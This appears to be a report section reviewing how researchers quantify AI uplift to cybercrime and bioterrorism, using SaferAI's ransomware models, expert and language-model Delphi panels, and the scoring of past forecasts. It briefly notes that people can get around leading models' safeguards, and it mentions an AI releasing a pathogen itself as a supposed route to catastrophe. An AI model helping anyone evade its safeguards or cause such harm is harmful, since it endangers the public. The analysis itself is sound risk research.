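The main study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers whole crimes. The researchers chose nine combinations of attacker, target and method, favouring crimes that were already common and that AI seemed likely to help with.

| Attacker | Crime |
|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Diverting a smaller company's invoice payments |
| One to three criminals | Stealing data with bought passwords and demanding money |
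| One to three criminals | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
| About ten professionals | Overloading a company's online services with traffic |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against a smaller company |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against a large company |
| State-backed group | Disrupting a regional electricity supplier |
| State-backed group | Disrupting a major electricity supplier |
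| A leading state's top cyber unit | Stealing designs from a weapons manufacturer |

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each model estimates a year's damage by multiplying SaferAI's four factors: attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage. Modest changes in several factors can add up to a large one, as in this invented example:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Share of the total increase |
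|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 240 | 1.2 times | 22% |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 times | 27% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% | 1.4 times | 40% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 | 1.1 times | 11% |
| Yearly damage | $100 million | $231 million | 2.31 times | 100% |

The last column divides up the total increase using the study's method. Because the factors multiply, each factor's share is the logarithm of its own increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase.

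The researchers split the chance of success into steps, using the names in a standard catalogue of attack tactics called MITRE ATT&CK, such as "initial access" and "lateral movement". Experts estimate the chance of each step on the assumption that the previous one worked, and the model multiplies these chances. Where an attacker can try two independent methods, A and B, and needs only one to work, the formula is:

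P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

For example, methods with chances of 30% and 20% give a combined chance of 44%.

The study represents each crime as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. Arrows lead from the model's scores on two tests, Cybench and BountyBench, to the factors. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. Each factor has a separate probability distribution for each level of test performance, so an evaluator can enter a model's scores and see how the estimated damage changes.

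Calculating the damage requires a computer simulation because each factor is a range rather than a single number. The simulation, known as Monte Carlo sampling, picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible yearly damage. Each total uses only one expert's estimates, so an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very high totals.

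For factors without a natural upper limit, such as the number of groups, the average of an expert's distribution is:

average = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6

If an expert's best guess is 200 groups and the fitted limits are 100 and 900, the average is 300. If the limits are 100 and 300, the average is 200, although the best guess hasn't changed. An estimate of risk can therefore fall because an expert gave a narrower range.

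In the study, expected damage rose with the AI of late 2025 for seven of the nine crimes, but fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The decreases were partly due to narrower ranges and a belief that AI tools of the time could mislead attackers or slow them down. Neither decrease came from the study's panel of human experts, which estimated only the ransomware attack on smaller companies. For the other eight crimes, language models playing the role of experts supplied the estimates of AI's effect, and one cybersecurity expert checked them for implausible values.

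### What the human panel estimated

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated each of the ransomware model's ten factors at five levels of AI capability, so a full set had 50 estimates, each with a range and a written reason. They made these estimates in two rounds, following the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led an online discussion between the rounds. The experts had much more time than in the pilot.

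The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about the chance of success at each step. They also disagreed more about quantities when the imagined model could solve harder exercises. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. A minority of very high values raised the average estimate of total damage above the middle half of the distribution.

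Several experts doubted that better hacking tools would attract many new attackers, because the hardest part of joining the ransomware business isn't technical. LockBit, a criminal organisation that supplied ransomware to other groups, for example, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts expected criminals to work without such suppliers, particularly in countries with weak law enforcement. The experts also disagreed about the number of attempts. Some argued that AI would save groups a great deal of technical work, while others replied that more attacks would attract more police attention.

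One of the experts' sharpest disagreements was over whether victims would pay. A model that is good at hacking may not be good at persuasion. Some experts also argued that the decision to pay depends on company policy, and that law enforcement has professional negotiators who are far better than AI. Many found it hard to infer anything about payment from a hacking test.

The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the distance of their estimates from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. For an expert at 0.08, stated uncertainty was almost unrelated to how unusual the estimates were. This may be a sign of overconfidence, but the expert may also have had good reasons to disagree with the group.

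Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert's estimate for a factor was only a third as high with AI as without it. The researchers suspect that the expert ignored the baseline, although AI could in principle make criminals less effective. Another expert gave the same estimate for one factor at every level of AI capability.

The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as ranking which attack steps to defend first, and as estimates for others to criticize. Even comparisons between crimes need caution, because the estimates for eight of the nine crimes rely on simulated experts.

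### Weaknesses in the method

The baseline probably influenced the experts' answers. In the pilot, all seven final estimates for the easiest exercise were between 25.5% and 30%, close to the 25% baseline the researchers had supplied. The experts may have been right that such a weak model would barely help. But if the researchers had supplied 10% or 50% instead, the estimates might have been just as close to that number. Researchers could test this by randomly splitting a future panel in two and giving each half a different baseline.

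The main study's baselines came from crime statistics, case studies and the researchers' judgement, and one expert reviewed each model. To test this kind of review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but one reviewer's success is weak evidence that reviewers would notice smaller errors or mistaken beliefs they share with the researchers.

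Both panels were also convenience samples, made up of people who could be reached and were willing to help. Experts who think AI matters for cybercrime may be more likely to take part. One participant in the pilot also co-authored the paper.

Turning a test score into a level of capability introduces another error. The experts had to imagine a model that almost always solves every exercise up to a certain difficulty and usually fails above it. Real models fit this pattern less neatly. The best BountyBench result available to the researchers came from a model that solved five of 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The researchers added these ranks to get 113, then added the ranks of all the tasks, starting with the easiest, and stopped at the 14th because the next would have taken the total past 113 (1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105). They therefore treated the model as able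 to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

The human panel made no estimate for the 14th task, so the researchers used the nearest easier task the panel had considered. The paper ranks this substitute 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is correct, the researchers' rule should have selected the task ranked 3rd, and the panel's estimate for the AI of the time describes a more capable model than they intended.

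Some factors have little connection to either test. The researchers found no suitable test of social engineering (manipulating people), so they used hacking scores for those steps too. The experts then had to guess how persuasive a model would be from how well it finds software flaws. Murray and colleagues recommend replacing such guesses with uplift trials where possible.

The estimates also assume that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of the model without safeguards. If full use triples the damage, but only the attackers responsible for 40% of the original damage get access, the total rises by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3. The researchers suggest adding a factor for access, but left it out because people could still get around the safeguards of leading models. They also left out new defences because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

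Finally, the panel answered no seed questions, so nobody knows whether its members are good at this kind of estimate, and the simulation weights all nine equally. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions about uplift trials before the results are known, which would be a real test. One of their ransomware models also implies that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each group will carry out substantially more attacks in which it both steals and locks the victim's data, and they note that security companies could check this. But even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to AI, because AI models and criminal methods are changing at the same time.

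### What newer scores do to the estimates

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the top Cybench score at about 93% by July 2026. In the autumn of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the exercises it attempted. Murray and colleagues' rules exclude tests on which the best models score close to the maximum, so Cybench no longer qualifies.

The panels' estimates still cover a model that solves nearly all of Cybench, but they would be the same for a much stronger one. Current models are now at the top of the scale, where the pilot's two groups were furthest apart and the main panel's estimates of quantities varied most. The pilot's estimate of 40–65%, made for a hypothetical future model, now applies to current ones. It implies that a crime group with full access to a current model is 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely to produce working malware as one without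 AI. Checking this would require a count of failed attempts, which criminals don't publish.

Anterola and colleagues still list BountyBench as far from solved, with a top score of no more than five tasks out of 47. But this appears to be the 2025 result that the main study used, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do, since they are much better at hacking. An evaluator would have to rerun BountyBench on current models before using the mapping.

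For their own estimates, Anterola and colleagues replace Cybench with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model released before 2026 completed all 32 steps. Among models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six. The simulation is closer to a real crime than a set of puzzles is, so experts have less to infer. But ten attempts give imprecise success rates, with 95% intervals of about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview. The results also depend on how much computation the model is allowed to use.

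Anterola and colleagues then estimate the yearly damage that AI would add. As a placeholder, they use the chance of success at each step from SaferAI's ransomware model, although their simulated attack ends with control of the network, not a ransom. Most of the other inputs are their own assumptions. They calculate that keeping the added damage below $1 billion a year would mean cutting criminals' access to about 1.5% of what a publicly available model gives them. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of damage a year. That figure is proportional to the damage from all cybercrime without AI, which they take from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying only this input across that interval gives added damage of $13 billion to $133 billion a year.

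They present these figures as illustrative and base their proposed safety threshold on the simulated attack instead. A developer would have to add safeguards once the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's completion rate is above zero. With the type of interval they chose, a single success puts the lower end above zero however many attempts fail, so one lucky run is enough to trigger the rule, which the use of the lower end was meant to prevent.

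*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a different Bayesian network, which estimates the probability that a threat crosses a preset limit. Jackson and colleagues note that, unlike SaferAI's models, it includes defences as separate variables. This requires more estimates. A variable that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions can need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination, which is more than any panel could estimate carefully.

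Jackson and colleagues also held a workshop with 22 experts, who wanted tests designed for particular crimes. They also expect it to become harder to estimate the baseline, which is how well attackers do without AI. SaferAI could use crime statistics from before criminals widely adopted AI, but those figures are ageing, and newer ones will increasingly include attacks in which AI played an unrecorded part. Eventually, the only way to measure the baseline may be to run a trial in which participants are not allowed to use AI.

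## Forecasts of biological attack and other catastrophes, and how they have scored

Researchers can compare a panel's estimates of cybercrime with yearly losses, but biological attacks are too rare for that, so researchers often ask forecasters directly for the probability of a catastrophe. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check, and forecasters have also predicted the results of an experiment that ended within months.

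### The 2025 forecast of human-caused epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey so far on AI and biological weapons. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%.

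The forecasters then gave new probabilities for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a given capability by early 2026. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' medians and describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

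| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 (median expert) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

In the scenario with safeguards, AI companies stop users from getting around their models' refusals, and the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures would remove nearly 90% of the added risk.

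The difference between 0.3% and 1.5% isn't an estimate of uplift alone. An expert who imagines AI matching top virologists may also imagine faster progress in everything else, and raise the estimate partly because of that. Oddly, a high test score also raised the median more than AI enabling half of all non-experts to make a live virus, which is much closer to an actual attack. The experts may not have compared the scenarios with each other.

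Individual answers also varied widely around the medians. When Parry and colleagues asked a similar question later in 2025, the median was again 0.3%, but even within the middle half, answers differed by a factor of up to 200.

### Forecasts of other AI catastrophes

Estimates for AI risks in general are often much higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran in late 2025 with 272 AI experts. Each expert rated the risks they knew about, out of 24 kinds, by spreading their probability over five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

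On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to about 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

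The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth survey, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

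The panel also considered a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe of this size a 0.08% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1% and 10%.

| Event | Period | Probability | Average used |
|---|---|---|---|
| People cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3% | Median |
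| AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks cause over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21.0% | Mean |
| An AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% | Median |
| An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress) or 1% (rapid progress) | Median |

### Do the estimates fit together?

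Much of the difference comes from what counts as a catastrophe. A million deaths would be one of the worst disasters in modern history, but $100 billion in losses over five years is a fairly low threshold. Anterola and colleagues used an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year. At that rate, AI would reach the threshold if it were responsible for just 4% of cybercrime losses over the five years, provided that losses from many separate crimes can be added together. Some experts may have been thinking of cybercrime losses while others were thinking of a pandemic.

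Even so, the Delphi figures are hard to reconcile with those of the institute's panel. The panel's experts thought that if a major AI-driven event happened by 2050, there was a 25% chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying 62% by 25% gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. That is lower than the Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, even though an event with only 50 deaths would count under the panel's question. However, the Delphi study also includes harms such as the collapse of democracy, which the panel's question leaves out.

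Saeri and colleagues also report means, while the institute reports medians. If four people say 1% and a fifth says 50%, the median is 1% but the mean is 10.8%. Both are valid summaries, but an evaluator who compares one panel's mean with another's median may wrongly conclude that the panels disagree.

The five-level scale may have raised the estimates too. An expert with no idea how bad a risk is might spread the probability evenly across the levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe. In the experiment about cars that fail to start, people's estimates also depended on how the researchers divided up the possibilities. Researchers could test for this by giving half of a future panel a scale with more levels below catastrophe.

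The probabilities of the 24 risks are also difficult to combine. The chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least 89% if the risks were independent, but could be as low as 21.5% if the same event would set off all of them. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this joint probability, and they warn against reading their results as a high chance that at least one catastrophe will occur. They describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

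The biological estimates agree more closely. Righetti puts the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15%, or 1.0% with AI coaching. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed that model, and their median estimates were 0.1% without coaching and 0.6% with it. These estimates are consistent with the 2025 survey's 0.3% and 1.5% for epidemics with any human cause, a category that includes lone attackers. But Righetti also co-wrote that survey, so the two sets aren't independent.

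### Comparing the estimates with history

The 0.3% can't be confirmed with a simple base rate. In 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts forecast long-term dangers and tried to persuade one another. Williams reviewed the tournament's biological questions with the institute and reports that forecasters disagreed about whether to count only confirmed laboratory escapes and attempted attacks or suspected ones as well.

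The tournament's organisers planned to count disputed events as fractions. If experts thought there was a 30% chance that an epidemic had started in a laboratory, it would count as 0.3 of an event. One such epidemic in the 80 years since 1945 would give a base rate of about 0.4% a year, close to the panels' 0.3%. Counting it fully would give 1.25%, and leaving it out would give zero. The historical record therefore fits the panels' estimate, but it also fits estimates several times higher or much lower.

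Including smaller attacks gives a very different figure. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* counts 18 cases in which states used or may have used biological weapons between 1915 and 2000, which implies about a 20% chance per year. Most happened before the treaty that bans these weapons, and the countries responsible no longer have biological weapons programmes.

Experts and superforecasters in the tournament also disagreed much more about the overall risk from pathogens than about particular causes. Seven experts on biological risk gave a median of about 1% for human extinction from pathogens by 2100, more than 80 times the 0.012% given by 77 superforecasters. Yet their answers about laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons were fairly similar. Williams suggests that at least one group may not have connected its overall estimate to these specific routes, or that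 the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself. With only seven experts, the difference could also reflect who took part.

### Predictions of attack since 2005

In late 2004 and early 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar sent a survey about weapons of mass destruction to 132 national security experts, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) gives their estimates for four kinds of attack, including "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities".

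| Attack | Within 5 years, median | Within 5 years, mean | Within 10 years, median | Within 10 years, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Lugar put the combined risk of at least one such attack as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) report in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that none of the attacks had happened almost two decades later, and conclude that the experts predicted poorly.

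The experts may well have been too pessimistic, but we can't tell from the outcomes by how much. A 70% chance of an attack within ten years leaves a 30% chance of none, so ten years without one are only mildly surprising. The evidence about biological attacks is weaker still. If the mean five-year risk of 19.7% had continued for 20 years, the chance of no attack would have been 42%, or 66% using the median of 10%. Only the most extreme answers were clearly wrong, such as those of the four people who said that a nuclear attack within ten years was certain.

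The answers themselves are better evidence of careless estimation. The median estimate for a chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years, as though the second five years added no risk. Booker and colleagues also found unusually many answers between 50% and 59%, probably because many people said exactly 50%. Some of them may have meant only that they didn't know.

Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it and classed 105 of them as uncritical. If a panel's estimate of AI risk is published, it will probably be cited uncritically too.

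In 2008, a US commission made an even bolder forecast: terrorists were "more likely than not" to use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively and urgently (quoted in Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). No such attack followed, but the forecast is almost impossible to score because the commission could reply that the world did act.

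Several years later, experts still disagreed widely about how likely biological weapons were to threaten national security. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) surveyed them in a Delphi study, *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, after the US government paused funding for research that could make influenza more dangerous. Boddie and colleagues call this kind of assessment "fraught with uncertainty".

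### Predictions of AI progress

Forecasts about AI itself are much easier to check. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that language models later achieved on three tests.

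| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters gave the actual results less than half the probability that the experts did. There were only three questions, and anyone who underestimated AI in general would have missed all of them. Still, this is a reason not to assume that forecasters with a good record on world politics will also forecast AI well.

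The 2025 biosecurity survey had the same problem. Most participants expected AI to match the best virology team only after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model, they found that it had done so by April 2025, only months after the participants made their forecasts.

The condition attached to the 1.5% estimate has now been met. Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group after August 2025, when AI had already passed the virology test. The group's median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question was slightly broader and also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Perhaps these forecasters hadn't heard about the test result, or thought it mattered less than the earlier group did. Either way, an evaluator can't simply raise the estimate to 1.5% because a model has passed the test.

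### Forecasting the Active Site trial

The survey by Parry and colleagues is the best test so far of whether forecasters can predict uplift. Before Active Site's results were available, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted what share of each group of novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks. The last two columns below are calculated from the medians.

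| Forecasters | Internet only | AI and internet | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. The virologists know this work best, yet they overestimated the novices most. They may have forgotten how hard the techniques were to learn, or imagined novices with more guidance than the trial provided.

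Only nine people in the trial succeeded, so chance could explain some of the errors. The internet group's result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15%, so neither the superforecasters' forecast of 8% nor the overall median of 12% was clearly wrong. The AI group's result is compatible with a rate of up to about 13%, so even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% was probably too high, and the virologists' 40% was far too high.

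A group's forecasts can be less accurate for success rates than for uplift. The virologists predicted the success rates least accurately, but their medians imply the smallest relative benefit from AI, and the actual ratio was closer to theirs than to the superforecasters'. All the differences in the table are larger than the trial's upper limit of 6.9 points. But the trial's interval for the ratio includes all the forecast ratios, so the trial can't show which group was right about the relative benefit.

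The superforecasters' lead over the experts is also uncertain. None of the differences Parry and colleagues tested between groups of forecasters was statistically significant. When they repeatedly drew new samples from the same forecasters, the three groups kept the same ranking in more than 75% of the samples, so the ranking is likely but far from certain.

The superforecasters may also have benefited from a habit of expecting little change. This helped when novices using AI did worse than almost everyone expected, but hurt in the tournament, when AI models did better than expected. Across both tests, forecasters underestimated how well models could answer written questions and overestimated how much models would help people in a laboratory. An evaluator who corrects for only one of these errors could make an estimate worse.

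### How the results changed estimates of risk

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results and one another's predictions. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

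A small change is reasonable because the question included attacks by trained scientists and accidental releases from laboratories, which have little to do with whether a chatbot can teach a novice. The forecasters made larger cuts to their estimates of whether novices could produce a virus from start to finish, which is much closer to what the trial measured.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 would affect the risk. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. A fivefold increase in laboratory success, from 5% to 25%, roughly doubled the estimated risk, which suggests that forecasters don't expect harm to rise in proportion to novices' skill.

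These answers don't fit well with the first survey, though. The median forecaster originally expected 27% of the AI group to succeed but put the risk at only 0.3%. By the relationship above, that success rate implies a risk of about 0.7%. Forecasters may have treated the hypothetical results as more surprising than their own expectations warranted, which is a common problem with conditional forecasts.

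The forecasters' estimates of risk were also much closer together in the second survey, which Parry and colleagues see as growing consensus. Some of the change is probably due to learning, but people who see one another's estimates also tend to converge even when nobody has new evidence, and we can't tell from the survey how much each contributed.

The next test of these forecasts may be a repeat of the trial. The median forecaster expects 7% of the AI group to succeed with models from 2026, and 11% with models from 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 spans only 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, chance could easily move the result by three points in either direction, so a single repeat would not show which of these forecasters was most accurate. It could reveal a large error, for example if the true success rate were 25%.

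### What a year without an epidemic shows

Suppose an evaluator thinks the yearly chance of a major epidemic is equally likely to be 0.3% or 1.5%. If 2028 passes without one, their confidence in the lower estimate should rise only from 50% to 50.3%, because both estimates made a year without an epidemic very likely. After ten such years it should be about 53%, and reaching 95% would take about 240 such years.

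A single human-caused epidemic would be far more informative. The higher estimate makes one five times as likely, so an epidemic should raise the evaluator's confidence in that estimate from 50% to 83%. Forecasters of rare disasters can therefore look right for decades, whatever probability they choose, until a disaster makes them look badly wrong.

Experiments can provide evidence much faster than waiting to see whether an event happens. In this example, ten years without one would lower the evaluator's average estimate of the risk from 0.9% to about 0.86%. The eight-week Active Site trial lowered the median forecast by a third. But the trial didn't test how laboratory success relates to epidemics, so that change still depended on the forecasters' judgement about the relationship.

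Williams suggests asking more short-term questions about things that affect the risk, such as how many DNA companies will voluntarily screen their orders. The institute's AI panel already has some short-term questions. Its experts expect losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, or $70 billion if it is rapid. For 2026, they forecast $25 billion if progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's next yearly figures will provide a first check, although scoring the forecasts will also require a judgment about whether progress was slow or rapid.

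### Attackers who adapt

Some critics doubt that these probabilities make sense, because attackers choose whether to attack. In a 2008 review of the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment, the US National Research Council objected to treating attackers' decisions as chance events with fixed probabilities, since an intelligent attacker responds to what the defender does.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. An attacker can use route A, which works 10% of the time, or route B, which works 6% of the time. An analyst estimates from past cases that the attacker has an 80% chance of choosing A, so the overall chance of success is 9.2%. A new safeguard then cuts A's success rate to 1%. If the analyst leaves the 80% unchanged, the overall chance falls to 2%. But an attacker who learns about the safeguard will switch to B and succeed 6% of the time. The analyst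 would therefore expect the safeguard to prevent 78% of successful attacks, but it would prevent only about 35%.

One reply is that a probability can describe the analyst's uncertainty without implying that the attacker chooses at random. A chess player can reasonably give a 70% chance that an opponent will castle, and revise that estimate after every move. On this view, the analyst's mistake was keeping the 80% estimate after the safeguard changed the attacker's options. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by estimating the attacker's choice separately for each set of defences.

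The main alternative is to model the attacker as someone who picks the best available option. This accounts well for attackers switching between options, but the analyst needs to know what the attacker wants, knows and can afford, and usually has to get that from experts too. Real attackers also make poor choices, stick with a favourite method or fail to notice a safeguard. Righetti surveys the long debate that followed and makes more modest recommendations, which are keeping models simple, describing the threat in words as well as numbers, and including a representative range of experts.

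The objection is most serious for estimates of how well safeguards work. The experts in the 2025 survey thought safeguards would reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. If they assumed that attackers give up when a model refuses or a DNA company rejects an order, the 0.4% estimate is too optimistic, because some attackers would try another model or supplier. If they had already allowed for this, lowering the estimated benefit of safeguards to account for switching would count it twice. A future survey could resolve this by asking each expert what they think a blocked attacker would do next.

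## Using language models in place of expert panels

Estimating an attacker's choices separately for every set of defences would add many more questions for experts, who already face too many. SaferAI's ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each expert, and its nine cybercrime models together need thousands. Murray and colleagues estimate that one risk model takes up to a month of part-time work by people with a rare combination of skills. A language model can produce the same number of estimates in minutes, so researchers have begun to test language models as substitutes for the experts.

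### How a simulated panel works

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, run a Delphi study with language models as both the panelists and the mediator. The evaluator writes the question and supplies the evidence. Five copies of one model receive this material, each with a different assigned role, or persona. For cybercrime, the personas are a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each copy gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. The mediator then sends back an anonymous summary, the panelists revise their answers, and the evaluator takes the mean, or the median if the quantity is skewed.

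A three-round Delphi study with people usually takes three or four months. Lorenz and Fritz repeated three published human studies with language models for about $179 and roughly an hour of computing time. At that price, an evaluator can change one piece of evidence or reword a question and run the whole study again.

### Predicting test scores

Nobody can check an estimate of a crime group's chance of success, so Lorenz and Fritz first tried the method on numbers they could check. They collected the published success rates of AI agents on Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, three sets of hacking tasks. CyberGym requires agents to write code that triggers known software flaws, 1,507 in all. Lorenz and Fritz then hid one rate at a time and had a simulated panel predict it from the others in a single round.

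| Test set | Correlation with true rates (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1) | Average error in points (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1) | Error from using the other agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

The predictions were good, although part of the BountyBench correlation was easy to achieve. The agents found at most 12.5% of the flaws but repaired between 25% and 90%, so anyone who knows that repairing flaws is easier than finding them will get a high correlation. Within a single type of task, the correlation was about 0.71.

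Memory of the published scores doesn't seem to explain the results. BountyBench and CyberGym came out after both models' training data ended. For Cybench, Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall each score without seeing any others, and the average errors rose to 18.9 and 13.4 points.

The panelists' stated ranges were much less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. An evaluator who treated them as 90% intervals would make the total look far more certain than it was. On CyberGym, the predictions were also furthest off when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Estimating the risk from a new, stronger model requires the same kind of extrapolation.

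These scores serve as a kind of seed question, but they are poorly suited to estimating crime. It's possible to rank AI agents correctly without knowing anything about how quickly companies notice an intrusion or how often victims pay. Even the connection between a hacking exercise and the matching step of an attack is doubtful. Krys, a researcher at SaferAI, reports that some experts considered the exercise they were given irrelevant to the step they had to estimate.

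Seed questions from unpublished trials or phishing exercises would be better. A simulated panel could also answer hundreds of seed questions, so its performance weights would depend much less on luck than a human panel's.

### Comparing simulated and human panels

In SaferAI's pilot, the two human groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A, the more worried group, by 5.0 points, while the Opus 4.1 panel differed from it by 12.8 points and generally gave higher estimates. Lorenz and Fritz point out that GPT-5.1 was closer to Group A than Group B was. But GPT-5.1 must also have differed from Group B by at least 11.6 points on average. When human groups disagree this much, matching one of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

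Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's main ransomware study. The simulated panels' probabilities were close to those of the nine human experts, but their counts were not. The table gives the median estimates for AI able to solve the hardest exercises. The last row is the product of the first two.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
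| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Switching from GPT-5.1 to Opus 4.1 would therefore multiply the estimated number of attempted attacks by about 19. The panels' written reasons don't help in choosing between the two, because both panels listed the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market.

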